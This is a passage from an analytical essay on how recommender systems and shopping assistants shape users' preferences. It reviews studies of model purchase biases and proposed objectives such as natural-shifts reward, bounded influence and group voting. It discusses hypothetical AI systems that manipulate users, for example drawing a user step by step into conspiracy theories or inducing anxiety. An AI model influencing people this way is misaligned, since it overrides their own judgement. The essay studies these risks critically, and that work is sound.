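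Customers who dislike how a company treats them can go elsewhere. Bowles notes that the threat of leaving is most effective when the price is above the cost of serving one more customer, because the seller then loses money when a customer leaves. By that standard, users of a feed have a strong position, since serving one more user costs very little and the platform's profit falls by nearly all the revenue a departing user brought in. But leaving a social platform means leaving the friends who use it, and someone who leaves an assistant may lose the memory and connections she has built up. InternetUA's *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (2026), drawing on The Verge, reports that Meta and OpenAI expect these connections to tie users more closely to their services.

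Even if switching were free, a company would lose users only over changes they object to afterwards. Bob, once converted, has no reason to leave the service that converted him. Competition would stop an assistant from annoying people, but it could reward one that made them like what it was good at providing. Similarly, smokers can change brands whenever they like, but competition between brands gave tobacco companies no reason to make cigarettes less addictive.

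### Assistants that buy things

The two processes meet when an assistant shops for a user. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots, which can browse, send emails and make purchases for a user, to people on its $20-a-month plan. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an assistant finds that a television is now $300 cheaper than when the user bought it, and starts a refund request once she approves. Meta's Muse also asks before it buys anything. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, so a recommender may pick the video that interests a user and an assistant may then buy the ingredients. Meta says that Muse doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems and that people can opt out of training on their interactions.

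These purchases cost money, but the user may contribute only a single tap. Suppose 60 in 100 people would choose brand A over brand B if they compared the two. An assistant proposes A to everyone, and only a quarter of the 40 who would have chosen B object. The sales record would then have 90 purchases of A and 10 of B. If the assistant had proposed B and the same share had objected, the record would have 85 purchases of B. A learner that treats purchases as revealed preferences would be estimating the effect of the assistant's proposals along with the users' tastes.

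Some of those proposals may depend on things no user cares about. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had three models shop in a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows, without telling them the buyer's requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. No model ever picked certain brands of stapler. All three favoured the top row. By the researchers' estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 times as likely to choose a product there as an identical one directly below it. Telling a model to ignore position made little difference.

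When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, and the products' market shares changed substantially. Developers have since released much better models, so these biases may be gone. A personal assistant that knows its user should also choose less uniformly than a model shopping for a stranger. But if an update to a widely used assistant introduced such a bias, it would change what many people bought at once, even though what they wanted hadn't changed. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) emphasises that AI agents' biases are uniform and consistent, which makes them easier for sellers to exploit. Allouah and colleagues tested this by having an AI seller rewrite product descriptions, and one round of rewriting significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter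 of their experiments.

When goods are scarce, a shared bias can change prices without changing what anyone consumes. Suppose an assistant persuades both Nina and Omar that item 1 is worth 2 more per unit than they thought before. If the items were free videos, both would watch only video 1. In the market with just the two of them, each still ends up with half of each good, but the price of good 1 rises from $1 to $1.40 and the price of good 2 falls to $0.60. (With half of each, a unit of good 1 is worth 3.5 and a unit of good 2 is worth 1.5, the same ratio as the prices.) A learner that looked only at quantities would detect no influence, even though whoever sells good 1 would earn 40% more.

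Where prices can't adjust, agents have to compete in other ways. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that services are preparing for many agents persistently trying to get tickets and bookings. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

Delegation may also change the prices people face. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, ran 720 simulated conversations in which an AI buyer shopped for headphones from an AI seller. In half of them, the buyer was given no budget, only a description of a consumer, such as a consultant who often takes long flights. The researchers had written each description to match a maximum price between $50 and $500. Another model then read the conversation and estimated that maximum. Its estimates rose by about $100 on average for each $100 increase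 in the intended maximum, and the typical error was $48.

When the buyer instead had a confidential budget and no description, the estimates rose by only $21 for each extra $100. Removing every personal detail from the conversations in the first group barely helped, because the buyer's questions and hesitations still indicated what kind of customer it represented. The consumers were invented, so the experiment can't show how accurate a seller's estimates would be for real ones. But the description makes the assistant useful, so a user can't easily withhold it.

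A seller with such estimates could charge each person close to the most she would pay. If her assistant had raised that maximum by persuading her that the headphones were worth more, the seller could charge her most of the increase.

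## Alternatives to a fixed preference target

Suppose Maya has just joined a video service that shows her a plain list of new videos from accounts she follows. The service could instead give her a feed of documentaries or a feed of comedy clips. After a month of either feed, she would like it much more and the other much less. The table gives invented scores for a month of each feed.

| Maya's tastes | Documentaries | Comedy | Plain list |
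|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| After a month of documentaries | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| After a month of comedy | 1 | 9 | 4 |

A month of the plain list returns Maya to the tastes she has now. Whichever feed she gets, she will later say that the service chose well. Most people would want to protect Bob from the conspiracy theories, but neither of Maya's futures looks like a mistake, so her case is a harder test for proposals that give up on a fixed target.

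### Four repairs to the reward

Besides the current, initial, final and one-step rewards, Carroll and colleagues examine four objectives meant to limit the system's influence or choose a better judge. In the formulas below, $\pi$ is the system's policy, $v_t(\theta)$ is the score Maya would give month $t$ if she had tastes $\theta$, and inaction means showing her the plain list.

The natural-shifts reward scores each month by the tastes she would have had by then without the system:

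$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\text{inaction})\,v_t(\theta)\Big].$$

This objective is based on the premise that tastes people develop without the system have more authority than tastes the system gives them. If Maya's tastes would otherwise stay the same, the service shows her comedy because of a one-point difference, and she comes to love it. The objective doesn't reward the service for changing her tastes, but it doesn't prevent the change.

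Suppose that without the service, her friends would have got her into documentaries by the third month. A service that targets those tastes would show comedy for two months and documentaries after that. But by the third month she is used to comedy and scores documentaries at 1, so the service is catering to tastes she never developed. The baseline is also ambiguous if her friends like documentaries because the same service recommended them. Her tastes "without the system" then depend on whether we imagine switching off only her feed or everyone's. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice.

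A stricter repair bans any change to how her tastes would have evolved:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t v_t(\theta_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\text{inaction}).$$

Both feeds change her tastes within a month, so she gets the plain list. In the final month, though, the service would show her comedy, because the constraint doesn't cover the tastes she leaves with. This rule doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so it would stop a good teacher as well as a manipulator. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, it recommends only inaction.

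The designer could instead pick one privileged set of tastes, $\theta^*$, and maximise $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t v_t(\theta^*)]$. Maya gets comedy if $\theta^*$ is her current tastes or her comedy tastes, and documentaries if it is her documentary tastes. The formula does not determine $\theta^*$, so someone still has to choose it. The tastes she would have after trying both feeds are an appealing choice, but in this example they depend only on which feed she tried last.

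Dietrich and List offer a deeper candidate, the stable rule for weighing properties that underlies a person's changing rankings. In their example, someone choosing a cake with both sweetness and health in mind ranks a healthy cake that isn't sweet above a sweet, unhealthy one. If documentaries make informativeness salient to Maya and comedy makes humour salient, she may have a similar considered ranking, provided that both properties are sometimes salient at once. If they never are, her choices can't reveal how she weighs one against the other, and the rule needn't rank them at all. An engineer could remind her of both properties and ask her to choose, but would still have to explain why that choice should count for more than a month of watching.

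The last repair is unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if every set of tastes Maya could come to have ranks it at least as high as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t v_t(\theta)\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{inaction}}\Big[\sum_t v_t(\theta)\Big]\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta.$$

Showing only documentaries fails because, under Maya's comedy tastes, they score 1 a month and the plain list scores 4. Showing only comedy fails in the same way under her documentary tastes. But a year with six months of each passes. It scores 60 points under both sets of acquired tastes and 66 under her current tastes, compared with 48 for the plain list. Carroll and colleagues also require that no other passing policy raise one of these totals without lowering another. The service could still show documentaries for five, six or seven months and comedy for the rest of the year. If the other feed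 scored below −1 under each set of acquired tastes, no mix would pass and Maya would get the plain list again.

The test also ignores the order of the months, which matters a great deal to Maya. If she gets six months of documentaries followed by six of comedy, her scores at the time add up to 96. If the feeds alternate, she is always used to the feed she has just lost, and her scores add up to 16, a third of what the plain list would have earned. The two schedules score equally under all three sets of tastes, because each set is applied to the whole year as if she had held it throughout. So a policy can do well under all three sets and still leave Maya unhappy with her feed almost every month.

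Unambiguous desirability can also permit influence that looks doubtful for other reasons. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. This influence meets the criterion, but Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether it is acceptable.

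All four repairs have one clear advantage over maximising current reward. Adding the same amount to every score Maya gives with her comedy tastes doesn't change which policy they select, because the system can't change how much weight those tastes get. The repairs therefore don't depend on the unknown $g(S)$ for her own state.

### Welfare without fixed tastes

In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker asks how to choose between two bundles of goods if people prefer whichever one they are used to. He concludes that comparing them directly isn't really feasible and proposes judging changes over time instead. He counts a change as an improvement if the person prefers her new situation to her recent past, according to the tastes she has when the change happens.

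By this standard, either feed would improve on the plain list, since Maya now scores the feeds at 5 and 6 and the list at 4. Once she is used to documentaries, however, a switch to comedy lowers her score from 9 to 1, and the reverse switch is just as bad, so neither feed improves on the other.

Von Weizsäcker calls preferences adaptive if getting used to something makes a person value it more relative to the alternatives. His main result is that, under some technical conditions, a series of improvements can't lead such a person back to where she started. Suppose instead that Maya quickly tired of things, so that after a month of documentaries she scored them at 1 and comedy at 9, and the reverse after a month of comedy. She would then see every switch as an improvement, and the service could move her back and forth forever with her full approval. An engineer could check for such loops by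 offering users a series of swaps.

If there are no loops, there may be a fixed target after all. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013), a later draft, describes a "quasi-utility function" $V$ that doesn't change when preferences do. One bundle has a higher $V$ than another exactly when a person can reach it from the other through a series of improvements. $V$ would be very useful for value learning because it would also predict what people choose in the long run, after they have adjusted.

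The theorem assumes that a person's long-run choices from a given budget don't depend on the tastes she starts with. But Maya, with the same free hours each evening, settles on documentaries or comedy depending on which she got used to first. Von Weizsäcker recognises that such a person can get stuck with a choice that is only locally best, but he leaves many of the resulting welfare questions open. So his theory could supply a target only for users whose long-run choices don't depend on their initial tastes.

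His approach rests on what he calls the Improvement Axiom, that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even if they know their preferences will change on the way. This is plausible for rising incomes, the case he has in mind, but less plausible for a recommender that can choose the size of each step. The axiom wouldn't justify converting Bob all at once, because he scores the first conspiracy theory far below doing nothing. But it could justify leading him there through a series of slightly stranger videos, each of which he prefers to the last by the time he sees it, even if he would have rejected the final views at the start.

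The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues, in Tomašev and colleagues' summary, that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of the values of her past, present and future selves. If Maya's present self and the self she would become get equal weight, comedy wins with an average of 7.5 (from 6 and 9), against 7 for documentaries (from 9 and 5). This result assumes that a 9 means the same thing for both selves. If we halve every score that she gives with her comedy tastes, documentaries win by 5.75 to 5.25. As with Bob, we can't tell from her choices which numbers are right, so this method needs information that the four repairs did not. It also needs weights, and a person who expects to become a fanatic might reasonably give that future self very little.

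One alternative is to let Maya judge for herself. Defenders of nudges, small changes in how people are offered choices, often say that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgement. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein ask whether that standard still works when an intervention changes the judgement used to assess it. The standard is too permissive if Maya judges afterwards, because she would approve of documentaries, comedy or any other feed that succeeded in making her like it. If she judges beforehand, she is guessing about experiences she hasn't had. Tomašev and colleagues cite Paul's earlier argument that some experiences are transformative, in that they change both what people know and who they are. On that view, holding Maya to her present judgement could deprive her of a change worth having.

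### Judging how tastes change

Since Maya's scores are symmetrical, any formula that favours one acquired taste over the other must use information besides the scores. That information could be about the process that produced each taste. Nora Ammann, whose work Carroll and colleagues cite, frames the issue as one of legitimate value change. The question is then which kinds of influence are acceptable, rather than which resulting taste is better.

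Suppose Maya came to like documentaries because she learned enough to follow them, and comedy because autoplay kept her watching past midnight. A legitimacy test could favour documentaries even though she ends up equally happy with either. To apply it, an engineer would have to record information that ratings omit, such as whether she knew what the feed was doing and could turn it off, and whether alternatives stayed easy to find. If both feeds meet these conditions, the test can't be used to choose between them. People also disagree about what counts as legitimate, so somebody has to set the standard.

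Kanwal and Tran turn similar concerns into five constraints on a system that otherwise tries to maximise a person's well-being.

| Constraint | What the engineer would measure | Implication for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among her immediate wants, goals, identity and values | Counts against comedy if it crowds out things she cares about |
| Reflective endorsement | Her regret at the end, judged by her final preferences | Permits both feeds |
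| Bounded influence | How far and how fast her preferences move from a baseline | Permits or forbids both, depending on the limit |
| Epistemic integrity | Growth in factual errors that affect her preferences | Rules out documentaries that mislead her |
| Empowerment | Her control over what happens next | Favours the feed that is easier to leave |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since the system can satisfy it by changing the person who judges. Inner coherence is a more selective test, but the service could also reduce the conflict among Maya's preferences by persuading her to stop valuing whatever comedy displaces. The constraints therefore have to be applied together, with bounded influence limiting how the system can satisfy the others.

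Kanwal and Tran's formula for bounded influence needs some correction, though. It measures the distance between Maya's average tastes under the system and her average tastes under a baseline. On a scale from −1 for comedy to 1 for documentaries, her current tastes are roughly 0. If the service picks her feed by flipping a coin, her average is 0 and the measured influence is zero, although she is certain to move a full point one way or the other. A platform that pushed half its users to each extreme would also satisfy the bound. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging would fix this.

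The formula also adds up the distance at every step, so a shift of 0.1 that lasts 100 months uses as much of the budget as a shift of 1 that lasts 10, and any permanent change eventually exceeds a fixed limit. That seems too strict for a lasting interest in documentaries that Maya is glad to have. A different baseline can make the constraint less strict, and Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with doing nothing.

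Kanwal and Tran say that optimisation becomes "ill-posed" when estimates of a person's preferences are uncertain, conflicting or unstable, and that the system should then keep her options open. For Maya, this might mean occasional comedy in a documentary feed and an easy way back to the plain list. The advice is sensible, but keeping options open has drawbacks too, since nobody develops a deep interest without neglecting something else. Kanwal and Tran present the constraints as a starting point, don't test them on users, and admit that they reflect normative choices and aren't uniquely correct.

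Tomašev and colleagues would measure how well a person's values suit her circumstances. They recommend assistants that update their picture of a user quickly, because an outdated one holds her back. Their model of evolving social norms also shows why continued use is a poor sign that things are going well. People decide how much to use the assistant according to how closely it matches them, with

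$$P(\text{use}) = e^{-\gamma d^2},$$

where $d$ is the gap between the user's values and the assistant's estimate of them, and $\gamma$ is how much she minds the gap. When circumstances drift steadily at speed $v$ and the assistant learns at rate $\lambda$, the gap settles at $v/\lambda$, however strongly the assistant influences her.

With their default values of $v=0.002$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\gamma=5$, she uses the assistant 99.8% of the time. If she learns from her circumstances at the default rate of 0.05, her own values lag behind by 0.04 when the assistant has no influence on her, 0.08 when its influence is 0.1, and 0.24 when its influence is 0.5. Yet her usage is the same in all three cases. Tomašev and colleagues call the general problem a trust trap.

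To apply this to Maya, the service would have to know which values suit her circumstances. The model rests on the assumption that such values exist and that people do better when their own values are closer to them. It gives no basis for choosing between two tastes that suit her life equally well. Tomašev and colleagues also note that resisting social norms can be morally necessary, so values that suit a person's circumstances aren't always good ones.

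Another approach is to ask people for their reasons as well as their rankings. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) advocates thick models of value, which represent why people want something and how their values relate to one another. These models are meant to separate lasting values from passing tastes, social pressure and addiction. A preference order can't do this, because someone who watches videos compulsively and someone who watches them out of real interest may rank them the same way.

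One method is Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. In one case, participants consider how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer looks for the criteria they would use to choose a response, such as whether it is kind or supportive, rather than recording whether they are for or against abortion. Maya's interview might reveal that she likes documentaries because they give her something to discuss with her father, and comedy because she laughs about it with her friends. Both feeds would then serve her wish to be close to people, and the service could ask her which one does this better.

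Edelman and colleagues also want to distinguish improvements in a person's values from drift. A new value might be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. A learner can then measure whether people can explain a change in a way that makes sense from their earlier point of view, which satisfaction scores don't show.

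But the interview can also influence Maya. Edelman and colleagues warn that, in long dialogues with AI systems, it becomes hard to tell a user's own preferences from suggestions she merely accepted, and an interviewer built on a language model could cause the same problem. Her reasons may also depend on the feed. After a month of documentaries she might describe comedy as a distraction from learning, while after a month of comedy she might describe documentaries as a way of avoiding people. A good test would be to randomly assign people different feeds, then interview them to see whether they agree on which changes were improvements. Edelman and colleagues say work on thick models is still mostly theoretical.

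### Choosing an equilibrium together

So far, the service has been choosing for Maya alone. If she and her friends influence each other, it is also choosing for them, so her judgement about her own feed isn't enough to evaluate its choices, even if nobody's tastes ever change.

Suppose a user belongs to a group of 100 friends who want to watch what the others watch. A feed's total value to each friend is its private value to them plus the fraction of the group that uses it. For 60 of them, the documentary feed has a private value of 1.1 and the comedy feed 1.0. For the other 40, these values are reversed. The group has two stable equilibria, one where everyone watches documentaries and one where everyone watches comedy.

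If everyone is watching comedy and the service asks each person which feed she wants, all 100 choose comedy, because even someone who leans towards documentaries gets 2.0 from staying and only 1.1 from switching alone. If everyone is watching documentaries, they all choose documentaries. The vote favours the existing equilibrium because each person chooses only her own feed, given what everyone else is watching, so the result reveals only conditional preferences.

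It is better to ask users which feed the whole group should use. Each of the 60 gets 2.1 if everyone watches documentaries and 2.0 if everyone watches comedy, while each of the 40 gets 2.0 and 2.1 respectively. Documentaries therefore win by 60 votes to 40, whichever equilibrium the group is in when it votes.

Forty people still lose, and social choice theory studies how to handle such disagreements. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that the usual training on human feedback pools everyone's comparisons without deciding how to reconcile them. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome, with weights $\theta_n$ for person $n$. They then summarise everything a model does by one vector $\psi$, its impact, so that her welfare is

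$$U_n = \theta_n^{\top}\psi.$$

Maximising total welfare then becomes a linear optimisation problem over the set of possible impacts. A designer can add limits on how much any person or group may lose, which would matter if documentaries made the 40 much worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues also identify rules that are strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. One is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random and would give this group documentaries 60% of the time. Another is to vote separately on each decision and count only which side each person is on, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

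When people influence each other, separate votes can block a change that most of them want. Suppose all 100 people in a group are watching comedy, and a majority wants to move everyone to documentaries. If the group votes on whether to move only Maya, she votes no because she would be watching alone, and the others vote no because they would have one fewer person to share comedy with. The same happens in a separate vote on each of the others, so the group unanimously rejects every individual move. The framework adds up welfare from separate decisions, so to capture this interaction a designer would have to treat an arrangement for the whole group as one decision.

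A more basic limitation is that the framework takes each person's weights as fixed. If the group's tastes adapt, asking the right question can still favour the existing equilibrium. Suppose that after a year of comedy, 11 of the 60 who leaned towards documentaries have come to prefer comedy. Documentaries now lose by 49 to 51. If a year on either feed leads everyone to prefer it, the group votes unanimously to keep whichever one it has. A strategyproof rule doesn't help, because everyone is already reporting her preferences honestly. Wojtowicz and colleagues also require a rule to be unanimous, meaning that it follows the group's preferences when everybody agrees. Such a rule would keep the group in either equilibrium, so whoever chose the original feed has in effect decided the vote.

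Von Weizsäcker expects something similar in politics. He argues that people with adaptive preferences resist change, so majorities vote for the default, but they may approve of a change once it has happened. He sees this as an argument for markets, where an entrepreneur can introduce a product that most people would have voted against. He also argues, in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), that stable and legitimate institutions depend on adaptive preferences. But people whose preferences adapt would also come to approve of a bad feed that a platform had imposed, so their later approval is weak evidence that the platform was right to impose it.

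People don't always prefer the existing equilibrium. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked TikTok users about the whole environment, they found that most were not content with the platform, despite being familiar with it.

Discussion before a vote may also help. Edelman and colleagues note that people often settle on fair and mutually beneficial equilibria by talking, or by imagining what they would agree to. Maya's friends might accept documentaries with a weekly comedy night, an option missing from the original ballot. To find out whether the result still depended on people's earlier feeds, a platform could randomly assign different feeds to two similar groups for a year, then ask both which arrangement they would choose for a third group. If both chose documentaries, that would be a good reason to start the third group with documentaries. If each chose its own feed, the result would depend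 on where people started however the votes were counted, and somebody would have to choose on other grounds.
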